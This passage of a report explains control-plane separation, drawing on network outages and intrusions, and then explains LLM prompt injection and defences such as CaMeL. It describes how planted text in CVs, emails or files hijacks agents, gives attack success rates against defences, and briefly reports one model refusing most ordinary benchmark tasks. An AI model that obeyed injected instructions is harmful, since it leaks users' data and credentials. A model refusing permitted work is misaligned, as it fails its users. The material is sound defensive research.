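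The researchers got further because Microsoft's software sent them a credential. When a customer asked to run a command in a container, a management component called the bridge contacted the customer's virtual machine. The connection went in the safe direction, from the controls to the workload, but the bridge included its own token in the message. Anyone with that token could run commands in any container in the cluster, including the one that ran the API server. The researchers already controlled the virtual machine, so they could read the token and use it.

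Microsoft found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw. It notified the customers whose containers had shared a cluster with the researchers and advised them to replace any sensitive credentials. It also stopped the bridge from sending its token to customers' machines.

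## Outages and intrusions that tested the separation, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2022, Google, Facebook and the Canadian telephone company Rogers each had a long outage in which engineers lost both the service and the tools they needed to repair it. In attacks discovered between 2020 and 2026, intruders took over network management software, telephone companies' routers and a console for managing office laptops, and used them to spy on or damage the organisations that relied on them.

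### Google Cloud, 2 June 2019

Google divides the machines at each site into several clusters with separate management software to limit the effect of any single failure. It runs the programs that control its network on several of these clusters for the same reason. A single maintenance job still stopped those programs at several sites at once (Google Cloud, 2019).

At 11:45 a.m. Pacific time, automation software began the job at one site by listing the programs to stop there. Two incorrect settings put the network control programs on the list, and a bug let the software stop clusters at other sites too. The network kept running on its last settings for several minutes, as Google had designed it to, and then the affected sites lost the routes between them. *An update on Sunday's service disruption* (Treynor Sloss, 2019) reports that the affected regions stopped using more than half of their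 network capacity.

An alert reached Google's engineers two minutes after the failure began, but their debugging tools ran over the same network and had to compete with customers' traffic for the remaining capacity. Google had backup plans, such as sending engineers to specially protected facilities and lowering the priority of less urgent traffic, but these took time to carry out. The engineers had found the cause and halted the automation by 13:01. By then the shutdown had wiped out the control programs' configuration, which the engineers had to rebuild and distribute. Full service returned at 16:10, four hours and 25 minutes after the job started.

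Google did not publish how many people were affected. Virtual machines in four of its cloud regions were unreachable throughout the outage. Treynor Sloss, a Google vice-president, wrote that about 1 percent of active Gmail users, or millions of people, had problems, and that traffic to Google's cloud storage fell by 30 percent.

### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's data centres exchange data over a private network called the backbone. *More details about the October 4 outage* (Facebook, 2021) traces the outage to a maintenance command that was supposed to check the backbone's capacity but disconnected all of it. Facebook had a tool for catching dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

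The failure then spread to the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into network addresses. Name servers at Facebook's smaller sites answered these lookups. If the servers at a site lost contact with the data centres, they stopped announcing their addresses to the rest of the internet, because the loss suggested a fault in the site's own connection. Every site lost contact at once, so all the name servers became unreachable even though they were still running.

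Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the usual network, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. The out-of-band network was also down. Facebook did not explain why, but the two networks probably shared a dependency. *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*, an analysis by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, lists the lack of out-of-band access among the causes of the outage.

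Facebook had to send engineers to its data centres, which were hard to enter, and the routers inside were hard to modify even on site. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that the outage also locked employees out of their offices and disabled a security login that ran on Facebook's own systems.

Data Center Dynamics reports that the outage lasted seven hours. *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) cites a Reuters report of nearly six hours and 3.5 billion users. The user figure appears to count everyone who used the company's apps, whether or not they tried to open one that day.

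Facebook argued that stronger everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That argument is reasonable for the locked doors and hardened routers but weaker for the failed out-of-band network, because an independent emergency connection could have had equally strict login checks.

### Rogers, 8 July 2022

Rogers sent its mobile and fixed-line traffic through one core network. Its regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission, had the consultancy Xona Partners review the outage. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) found that the trouble began at 4:43 a.m., during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, when Rogers staff deleted a filter from some of its routers.

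A filter limited how much routing information Rogers's distribution routers passed to its core routers. Without it, the distribution routers sent far more than the core routers could process. Rogers had not set a limit on what the core routers would accept, and they crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not reach 9-1-1. The outage lasted about 26 hours, although service returned gradually.

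Rogers's management network depended on its core network, and the network operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Staff also used Rogers phones and internet service, so they had trouble calling one another. Almost five hours into the outage, Rogers began sending staff SIM cards from other operators.

Engineers could not read the failed routers' error logs at first, and took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had made several changes that night, so it was hard to decide which one to undo. Technicians first concentrated on the core routers, because those had crashed, and overlooked the distribution routers that had overloaded them.

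### Circular dependency

A circular dependency exists when a system must be working before people can repair it. At Rogers, engineers needed the management network to repair the core, but the management network's traffic ran over the core. They got around this by sending people to the equipment.

Some circular dependencies are longer and harder to notice. Suppose a data centre's door checks badges against a login server in another city. The door reaches the server over the company's backbone, and a technician has to get through the door to repair the backbone. Each choice is sensible on its own, and everything works until the backbone fails. Engineers can look for such dependencies by listing what each repair tool needs, then what each of those things needs, and checking whether the list includes the system under repair.

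At Google, the tools still had a connection but lacked capacity. A diagram of only which systems were connected would not have shown this problem.

A circular dependency also removes most of the benefit of having a second network. Suppose the main network and the management network are each down 0.1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at once for one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. If the management network runs over the main one, both are down whenever the main network fails, which is nearly nine hours a year.

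After the outage, Rogers built a physically and logically separate management network. It also bought connections from other providers for its operations centre and other critical sites. Xona Partners judged the combined changes satisfactory and recommended satellite links for the most strategic sites.

### Static stability

A separate channel helps engineers repair a system, but customers need the system to keep working in the meantime. AWS addresses this with static stability, the practice of letting workloads run on their last settings. Google calls the same idea "fail static". Its network ran this way for only a few minutes in 2019, and the company promised afterwards to extend the period.

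Google's Cloud Endpoints manages requests to customers' programs. During the outage, services that customers had already set up kept running on their existing configuration, while new ones returned errors by default. Half of all attempts to send out new configuration failed until 4 June, two days later.

A long outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region on 20 October 2025 tested the same principle on a larger scale. According to AWS, two automated processes that updated DNS records interfered with each other and left an empty record for DynamoDB, its database service. Programs could not find the database for just over two and a half hours.

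The EC2 control plane used that database to keep track of its physical servers. It held a temporary lease on each server and had to renew the lease before it could put a new virtual machine there. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable. When the database returned, the control plane tried to renew so many at once that requests timed out before it could finish them, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, but launches did not fully recover until early afternoon, more than 11 hours after the database had.

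Virtual machines that were already running kept working. A web shop with enough of them could have kept selling if it didn't depend on the database or another affected service. But a shop that started extra machines each morning to handle daytime customers might have been overwhelmed. Static stability protects such a shop only if its owner pays to have the extra machines running before they are needed.

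Settings also become outdated while the control plane is down. If an administrator withdraws a former employee's access during that time, the workloads may continue to accept that person. Temporary credentials can expire, and nobody can replace a machine that breaks. At Google, the control plane for encrypted customer connections had entered a state that protected existing connections from incorrect changes. Engineers had to take it out of that state by hand, so some connections recovered 20 minutes later than the rest of the network.

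Facebook's name servers changed their announcements as soon as they lost contact with the data centres, which is the opposite of failing static. That rule works well when one site has a fault. When the check fails at every site, the cause is more likely to be something the sites share, and the servers could ignore the result and keep their announcements unchanged. Doing so might have kept some of the engineers' tools working, though Facebook's apps would have stayed down because the data centres were still disconnected.

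### Testing an emergency channel

An emergency channel can break without anybody noticing, because nobody uses it on an ordinary day. If the operator tests the channel once a year, a fault that appears at a random time goes undetected for six months on average. With monthly tests, the average falls to about two weeks.

A useful test has to disable what a real outage would disable. For the network with two switches and two servers, engineers could block the ordinary route to one switch, disconnect the usual login server, and try to reach the switch's console through another company's internet connection. They would then restore an earlier configuration and record how long the exercise took. They should also have to call in a colleague without using the company's phones or chat service.

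Facebook had for years run large drills, under the name "storm", in which it deliberately disconnected a service, a data centre or an entire region. SiliconANGLE (2016) describes signs at headquarters that warned even the kitchen staff of upcoming drills. Before one drill, the team forgot to tell other offices, and the traffic problems surprised employees there.

Facebook's drills helped it recover from the 2021 outage. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff had practised increasing the load gradually, and the services came back without another major failure. However, the company had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

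Rogers also held drills before its outage, but they did not reveal that staff had no other way to communicate or that the operations centre had no backup connection. After the outage, Rogers carried out several tabletop drills, in which people talk through an imagined emergency. These can clarify who should do what, but a participant may propose a phone call without realising that it would not go through. Disconnecting real equipment would expose that mistake, but it might also cause an outage. Operators can reduce this risk by starting with one site at a quiet hour.

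### SolarWinds, 2020

Separating management from the main network does not protect an organisation if the management software is malicious. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors and configures networks. An Orion server can reach much of an organisation's equipment and often stores passwords for it.

In 2020 attackers hid a back door in updates to SolarWinds' Orion software, which the company signed and distributed as genuine. About 18,000 customers installed them. The malicious code waited up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, and disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic. The attackers went further into only a small fraction of these networks. In February 2021 the White House said nine federal agencies and about 100 companies had been compromised, and in April the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

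The security company FireEye discovered the Orion back door in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or shut down affected Orion servers. This cut off the back door, but it also took away the program many administrators used to monitor their networks.

Orion servers needed broad access to the equipment they managed, but not necessarily to the whole internet. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from these servers would have neutralised the malicious code. It had seen this work on some networks, but said the rule was not practical for every agency. A management network with no route to the internet would have provided the same protection, though its administrators would have needed another way to bring in software updates.

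### Salt Typhoon and the guidance of December 2024

In late 2024, American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into telephone and internet companies. By the end of December, they had counted nine such companies in the United States. The intruders obtained records of who had called whom and listened to some calls of people in government and politics. At one company, a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers, according to White House official Anne Neuberger.

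Cisco's security researchers found that the group mostly logged in to Cisco equipment with stolen but valid credentials. It also captured traffic between routers and the servers that checked administrators' logins, probably to collect more credentials. The intruders used the same accounts and commands as employees, so routers could not easily distinguish between the two.

That December, agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance for communications companies. Like the NSA's 2020 design, it calls for a physically separate management network and dedicated computers for administrators. It also says the management network should block connections from one device to another. In the example with four devices, this rule closes the 12 paths between them.

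Another recommendation is that a company keep the approved router settings in a central store and send them to its devices, rather than treat a device's own copy as correct. If an intruder added a rule to a router, staff could then find it by comparing the router's settings with the approved ones. However, the central store becomes more valuable to an intruder, since a change there could reach every router.

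This design would have made the stolen passwords useless from the customer network, but officials have published too little about the individual companies to establish how many of the intrusions it would have prevented.

### Directive 23-02

In June 2023, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 23-02, which gives civilian federal agencies 14 days to act after they or CISA discover that a covered administrative interface is reachable from the public internet. The directive covers the administrative interfaces of routers, firewalls, servers' management processors and similar equipment.

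The agency can make the interface reachable only from an internal network, and CISA recommends an isolated management network for this. Or it can put a separate access check in front of the interface, which CISA prefers. The check has to be separate so that it can stop attackers from reaching and exploiting the interface's own login page, which may be faulty, as several flaws in management processors have shown.

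Soon after the directive appeared, the internet-scanning company Censys examined more than 50 federal organisations and found nearly 250 exposed interfaces that seemed to fall under it. The deadline forced agencies to deal with equipment they might otherwise have overlooked. But the directive applies only to civilian federal agencies, and it excludes the web portals and programming interfaces that customers use to manage cloud services. Those usually have to be reachable from the internet, so their protection depends almost entirely on controlling who can log in and what each account may do.

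### The wiped laptops at Stryker, 2026

Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, managed its employees' computers through Microsoft Intune, a portal that lets administrators install software on laptops and phones, change their security settings and erase lost devices. On 11 March 2026, attackers erased Stryker's machines on a large scale.

KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quoted an unnamed source as saying that the attackers appeared to have sent Intune's remote-wipe command to every connected device. According to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, another unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had taken over an Intune administrator's account and created a more powerful one. Consistent with these reports, CISA (2026) issued an alert after the attack about the misuse of legitimate device-management software, with specific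 recommendations for Intune.

Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, said the attack wiped 40,000 laptops, Healthcare Dive reported. Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. The two figures cover different equipment, but Lobo's is safer to use because the group had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

Early reports, and at first Stryker itself, said the attack involved no malicious software. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected this on 23 March, reporting that investigators had found a malicious file that ran commands and hid the intruders' activity but could not spread. The correction is consistent with the reports about Intune, since the intruders could have used the file to hide their activity and the Intune console to erase devices.

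The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Hospitals postponed some operations that needed custom-made implants. Britain's National Health Service set up a temporary ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In a later filing, Stryker (2026) told investors that its factories were fully operational again and that the disruption had materially affected its first-quarter results but probably not its full-year forecast.

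Separation helped protect Stryker's products from the attack. The company reported that its hospital beds, defibrillators and surgical systems ran independently of the affected office network and remained safe. Several of its online services ran on Amazon's and Google's clouds and continued to work. One still used a Microsoft service to check logins, but Stryker said the attack had not affected that component. These statements come from Stryker, which had an interest in reassuring its customers. An outside investigator, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, also found no evidence that the intruders had entered customers' systems.

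Static stability does not protect systems in a case like this. The laptops could have kept working without Intune, but Intune sent them valid commands and they carried them out.

### Does a control plane make the best target?

Critics object that a control plane concentrates power over many machines in one place, making it an especially valuable target for attackers. The Facebook outage prompted this complaint even though no attacker was involved. Johnny Young, a former IBM cloud security expert, told Communications of the ACM that, based on Facebook's own explanation, a hacker inside its network could have shut it all down with a single router command. ThousandEyes also named the central control of several data centres as a cause of the outage.

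The cases of Stryker's 40,000 laptops and the account with access to 100,000 routers support the objection. A separate management network gives an intruder fewer ways to reach the controls, but it doesn't reduce what the intruder can do after reaching them.

Removing the control plane would not remove this power, because somebody would still have to administer 40,000 laptops. Without a central system, the company might put the same local password on all of them, as many internet providers did with their routers. The company would also be slow to install an urgent security fix or cut off a stolen machine. The objection therefore justifies limiting what any one account or command can do, but gives little reason to put administrative traffic back on the workloads' network.

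### Least privilege

The usual first limit is least privilege, which means giving each administrator only the permissions their regular work requires. CISA recommends restricting both the actions a role allows and the devices it covers. An employee who supports the sales staff might be able to restart and update their laptops, but not erase them or access the factory's machines. Anyone who stole that employee's account would face the same limits.

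In an emergency, the person on duty may lack the necessary permission. If a worm is spreading through the factory at three in the morning, a technician who can manage only the sales laptops has to find someone else. An emergency account like the ones on internet providers' routers can save some of that time. Companies often lock its password away and raise an alarm whenever anybody uses it, because such an account is worth stealing.

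### Approval by a second person

CISA also recommends that a second administrator approve high-impact actions in Intune, such as erasing devices or changing permissions. Under this rule, an intruder with one stolen account could request a wipe but not carry it out. The rule has to cover permission changes because an intruder who can create administrators might otherwise create the second approver.

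Approval takes a few minutes when both people are available. At Rogers, staff had difficulty contacting one another for hours, so a strict two-person rule might have delayed the repair further. Operators can limit such delays by requiring a second person's approval only for certain actions. Erasing thousands of laptops could require it, since companies rarely need to do that within minutes, while one person could disconnect an infected machine alone.

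This arrangement depends on recognising dangerous actions in advance. Facebook's command was supposed to check capacity. Rogers initially rated its whole upgrade as high risk, but its scoring method took earlier success into account and had lowered the rating to "low" by the sixth phase. Rogers therefore made the change that caused its outage without laboratory testing or approval from more senior staff. Xona Partners found that Rogers' newer scoring method would have classified the change as high risk.

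### Independent cells

Operators can also split a control plane into cells, each of which manages only some of the machines. If Stryker's 40,000 laptops had been in 20 equal cells with separate administrators and logins, an intruder in one cell, or an administrator who made a mistake there, could have erased at most 2,000 of them.

Cells slow down changes that every machine needs. If the company sends out an urgent security fix one cell at a time and waits 15 minutes after each to check for problems, the last of the 20 cells receives the fix four hours and 45 minutes after the first. Sending the fix to every cell at once would avoid that delay, but a faulty fix would then break every laptop.

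Splitting a network is also expensive. After its outage, Rogers decided to build a separate core for its mobile service. Xona Partners expected this to contain failures better but to require more equipment and management work. The project was still unfinished when they completed their review. CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* required Rogers to report on its progress by July 2025.

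Cells must also be independent of whatever manages them. Google Cloud has described giving each zone, or group of data centre facilities, its own network control plane and dividing the work inside it further. But some components remained global. On 31 October 2019, a fault in Google Cloud's networking control plane caused up to 100% of requests to create, change or delete certain resources to fail, for a total of four hours and four minutes, according to the company. In the June 2019 outage, the clusters had separate management software, but one automation program could stop many of them at once. Google promised afterwards to make the clusters' own software reject such requests, whatever their source.

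## Language models receive instructions and data in one channel, 2022 to 2026

A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. The company that runs an AI agent writes standing instructions, a user types a request, and the agent fetches emails or web pages to work on. Any part of this text can influence what the model does next. Telephone exchanges had a similar weakness, which people exploited with blue boxes, until engineers moved the commands to a separate line. Nobody has found a way to do that inside a model.

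### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented by numbers. It uses all the tokens so far to estimate how likely each possible next token is, then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

Suppose the owner of the web shop uses an agent to handle email from suppliers. The harness is the ordinary program that runs the agent. It starts the sequence with the shop's rules, such as "never send customer data outside the company", followed by the owner's request for a summary of today's messages. The model then outputs a request to open the inbox. The harness opens the inbox and adds the text of the emails to the sequence.

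Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, express this formally. If p₁ and p₂ are the messages that the harness sends and r₁ is the model's first response, the model draws its second response from a probability distribution that depends on

p₁ + r₁ + p₂

where the plus signs mean joining the texts end to end. The shop's rules and the owner's request are in p₁, and the emails are in p₂. A supplier who writes an email is therefore writing part of the input that determines the agent's next action.

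Harnesses usually add markers to show where each part of the prompt came from, but the markers are also tokens in the sequence. Training can teach a model to give them weight, but nothing forces it to do so. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set out the agency's view in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He wrote that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, because they only ever process the "next token".

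### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison named it in 2022. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker puts it where the model will later read it, such as on a web page, and needs no access to the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does.

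People also mistake data for instructions. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, describes a chief executive who forwarded a fraudulent email to a secretary with the note "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary did what it asked.

The harm an injection can do depends on the agent's tools. A chatbot with no tools may give a bad answer, while an agent that can send email may leak the shop's customer list. The agent is then a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Hardy proposed a repair for the compiler, but David C argues that no such repair exists for a model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call.

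### Schneier's comparison with the telephone network

In May 2024 the security writer Bruce Schneier compared prompt injection to telephone fraud in which callers imitated AT&T's control tones. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, an essay on his blog, Schneier on Security, he wrote that AT&T could change the tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret, but could not stop the fraud while voices and commands shared a path. He expected the same of language models, where developers can block individual attacks once they know about them but attackers have endless variations to choose from.

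He credits Signalling System No. 7 with fixing the problem. Bell had started moving its commands to a separate channel before that, but the comparison does not depend on this detail.

Schneier himself points out that the comparison fails in one respect, since a model is useful because the text it reads changes what it does. The telephone network never needed a caller's voice to affect its switching, so engineers lost nothing by keeping the two apart. By contrast, if a supplier writes that a delivery has moved to Thursday, the owner wants the agent to change the calendar. Schneier calls this "a feature, not a bug", and says it also makes prompt injection possible.

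Telephone commands were also easy to recognise because they used a handful of fixed tones. Engineers could list every command and move it to the new network. Almost any English sentence can be an instruction to a language model, as CERT.at notes, so nobody could list them all.

Separate signalling made calls connect faster and saved Bell money, but agents built to keep instructions and data apart have so far completed fewer tasks than ordinary ones. This gives developers a commercial reason to keep both in one channel.

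SQL injection, an attack on databases, is a closer comparison, and it has a known fix. If the web shop builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the search box, a visitor can type something that the database treats as part of the command. With a parameterised query, the database receives the command first, with a gap in it, and then treats whatever fills the gap only as a value. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced developers to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. CERT.at had not seen an equivalent for models either. Unlike a database language such as SQL, ordinary English has no grammar that determines which words are commands.

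### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., April 2024) describes one response, which is to train the model to give some sources priority over others. The training examples show a lower-ranked source, such as a web page, contradicting a higher-ranked one, such as the operator, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked one.

The early results were weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which known attacks succeeded about 70 percent of the time against GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model trained this way.

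Newer models do much better on similar tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against each of five models with no outside defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement came with a loss of usefulness, as Fable 5 refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks even with no attack present, perhaps because it recognised the setting as a security test.

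A model that resists every attack in a fixed set may still be vulnerable to others, as Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted to their target had some success against every leading model. Repeated attempts also help attackers. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, which succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within a hundred. Training had made a successful attack less likely but did not limit what could happen after one.

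### Marking and filtering untrusted text

A second response changes the text the model receives instead of the model itself. The harness can put tags around a fetched web page, encode the page so it looks different from the instructions, or repeat the user's request after it. The harness can also use a second model to remove anything that looks like an instruction. David C accepts that marking makes attacks harder, but warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in infinitely many ways.

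These defences also did worse in later tests than in their developers' own. According to Narisetty and colleagues, researchers tested twelve published defences, including marking, filtering and special training, with attacks designed around each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although developers had originally reported almost no successful attacks against most of them.

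If a filter uses a language model, an attacker can also aim instructions at the filter itself. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that 99 percent detection is a failing grade in security. If an attacker sends a thousand different messages to an agent behind a filter with that detection rate, about ten will get through.

### CaMeL, a plan that untrusted text cannot change

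The third response is to assume that a model may be fooled and use ordinary code to decide what it can do. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces the idea to operating systems, where designers split a program into a small part with full privileges and a larger part that handles untrusted data with almost no privileges.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a similar split for agents. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google and ETH Zurich, developed this into a system called CaMeL.

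Suppose the owner of the web shop types, "Find the supplier's address in my last email and remind her about tomorrow's delivery." CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only this sentence and writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for the address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program that executes the plan line by line, fetches the email.
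3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the privileged model.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. The address came from an email, so it is untrusted. If it is not on the owner's list of known contacts, the interpreter asks her to approve the message.

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the plan, because the privileged model finished the plan before anyone opened the email. The instruction might still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the supplier's. Willison acknowledges that his original design had no defence against this, and CaMeL added the fourth step to deal with it.

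CaMeL's interpreter labels every value with a record of where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). If the program combines two values, the result inherits both records. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they describe a piece of data, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant permission to use a file. A separate policy determines what the agent may do with the data.

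The interpreter is a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, because every use of a tool has to go through it. It is also out-of-band, since the email's text reaches the program that makes the decision only as a labelled value.

Schneier wrote in 2024 that someday a researcher would find a way to separate the data and control paths. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025), he said that CaMeL "seems like an important advance". CaMeL creates separation by controlling what goes into each of its two models, but each model still receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, so the paths are not separated inside the model.

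### How well CaMeL works, and at what cost

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, against 84 percent for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output, which makes it slower and more expensive.

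Other researchers have confirmed the security result but found a larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's released code in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw is a competing system, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their tests, so the low score may partly reflect the adaptation. Garby and colleagues, who also built a competing agent, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. These results support the claim that CaMeL blocks the attacks in AgentDojo, but they do not establish a single figure for the loss of usefulness, which depends on the model, the tools and the strictness of the policies.

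Most of the failures occur because CaMeL's privileged model must plan before it reads any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds that it needs another can open the second one, but the privileged model has to anticipate that need. In tests on industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better planners may therefore reduce the loss further.

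The difficulty is greatest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write plans with a branch for each situation the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These plans averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading undefended agents. CaMeL's policies also helped less because, although a policy can restrict who receives an email, a click at a given point on the screen might do anything. An attacker who misleads the quarantined model about what is on the screen may therefore still influence which branch the agent takes.

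Partial versions of CaMeL may not work at all. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified defence for agents that type commands into a computer. It kept CaMeL's principle of fixing the policy from the user's request, but dropped the interpreter and the quarantined model. The researchers detected no reduction in successful attacks, though they caution that this result applies only to their adaptation. Buyers still have reason to ask which parts of the design a "CaMeL-style" product contains.

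### What CaMeL cannot protect

CaMeL controls actions, so it does little to prevent harmful text. If an email causes the quarantined model to write a false summary, the user will still see that summary. The design also relies on the assumption that the user's request is trustworthy, which is wrong if someone has persuaded the user to paste in a stranger's text.

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted material. If the owner says, "Do whatever the supplier asks in her email," CaMeL cannot write a complete plan without reading the email. It can ask the owner to approve each action, but people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that someone has to write and maintain the policies.

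CaMeL checks each action as it happens, which makes rules about a whole job hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires every incident report to be resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. No single action breaks this rule, because the agent violates it by leaving a report unhandled. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the entire plan before the agent starts and sends a faulty one back for repair.

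CaMeL's tracking of values also has gaps. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that private information could leak indirectly. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL fails to track what a value depends on. Their own system has a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound.

CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together. Suppose one agent reads the shop's email and another sends messages, and each has its own copy of CaMeL. If the first agent includes text from an email in its request to the second, the second trusts that text as if it came from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that almost any system of this type has the flaw if even one tool returns untrusted data. In their remedy, agents communicate through separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo,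 the average success rate of attacks was 12.9 percent with no defence, 0.2 percent with separate copies of CaMeL, and zero with the extra channel.

All of these figures come from fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of test that gave the marking and filtering defences their early reputations. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a different system that checks an agent's tool calls against rules. Progent had cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the test used one small model and one type of attack, and the researchers work for a company that sells agent security. Ordinary code is probably harder to fool than a model, but CaMeL still needs testing by determined attackers who know how it works.

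### A rule in the prompt is an in-band control

A rule written in a prompt is an in-band control because it reaches the model through the same channel as the data. If a shop's prompt tells its agent "Never delete an order", the model receives that rule in the same sequence as a customer's email, and the email can affect whether the model follows the rule. If the agent's database account lacks permission to delete orders, the rule holds whatever the email contains, because neither the customer nor the model can change the account's permissions by writing text.

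The NCSC now recommends relying on this second type of control. David C advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that do not use a language model and that limit what the system can do. He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to the level that person would have. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to issue refunds, because the stranger would not be allowed to. CERT.at similarly recommends treating a model as an enthusiastic intern, who might propose a calendar entry but should not delete appointments.

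Restricting what an agent can do makes it less useful, and some designers accept that openly. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a set of designs by 11 researchers that deliberately keep agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". Allowing an agent only to look up orders and draft replies rules out some tasks its owner might want done, but it also limits what an injected instruction can make the agent do.

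Prompts remain the only practical place for many rules. The shop can enforce a £50 limit on refunds in code, but not an instruction to be patient with upset customers. Such rules usually work when nobody is attacking the system, and the owner can tolerate an occasional failure. Where she cannot tolerate failure, she needs a check outside the model, such as a gateway or credential proxy between the agent and the shop's systems. If no such check is possible, David C advises that the job may not suit a language model.

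## Agent platforms that keep credentials, policy and logs outside the agent's environment, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent that reads text from strangers may follow instructions in it, so companies that run agents have begun to limit what a misled agent can reach. Their newer platforms keep credentials, rules and logs in separate programs, which the agent can use only through narrow interfaces.

### One container for everything

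Anthropic first built Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for its customers, with all of an agent's parts in one container. *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's engineering post from April 2026, explains that the harness, the log of the agent's work and the sandbox where it ran code shared this environment with the credentials. This was easy to build because the agent could edit files directly and engineers did not have to design connections between services.

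Suppose the owner of the web shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the checkout page. The shop's code is on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and the agent needs a token, which works like a password, to fetch it. If everything runs in a single container, the token might be in an environment variable, a setting that any program there can read. If an attacker has planted an instruction in a file the agent opens, the agent may send them the token. Anthropic writes that such an injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". An attacker with the agent's tokens could then start new sessions without the original restrictions and give them work.

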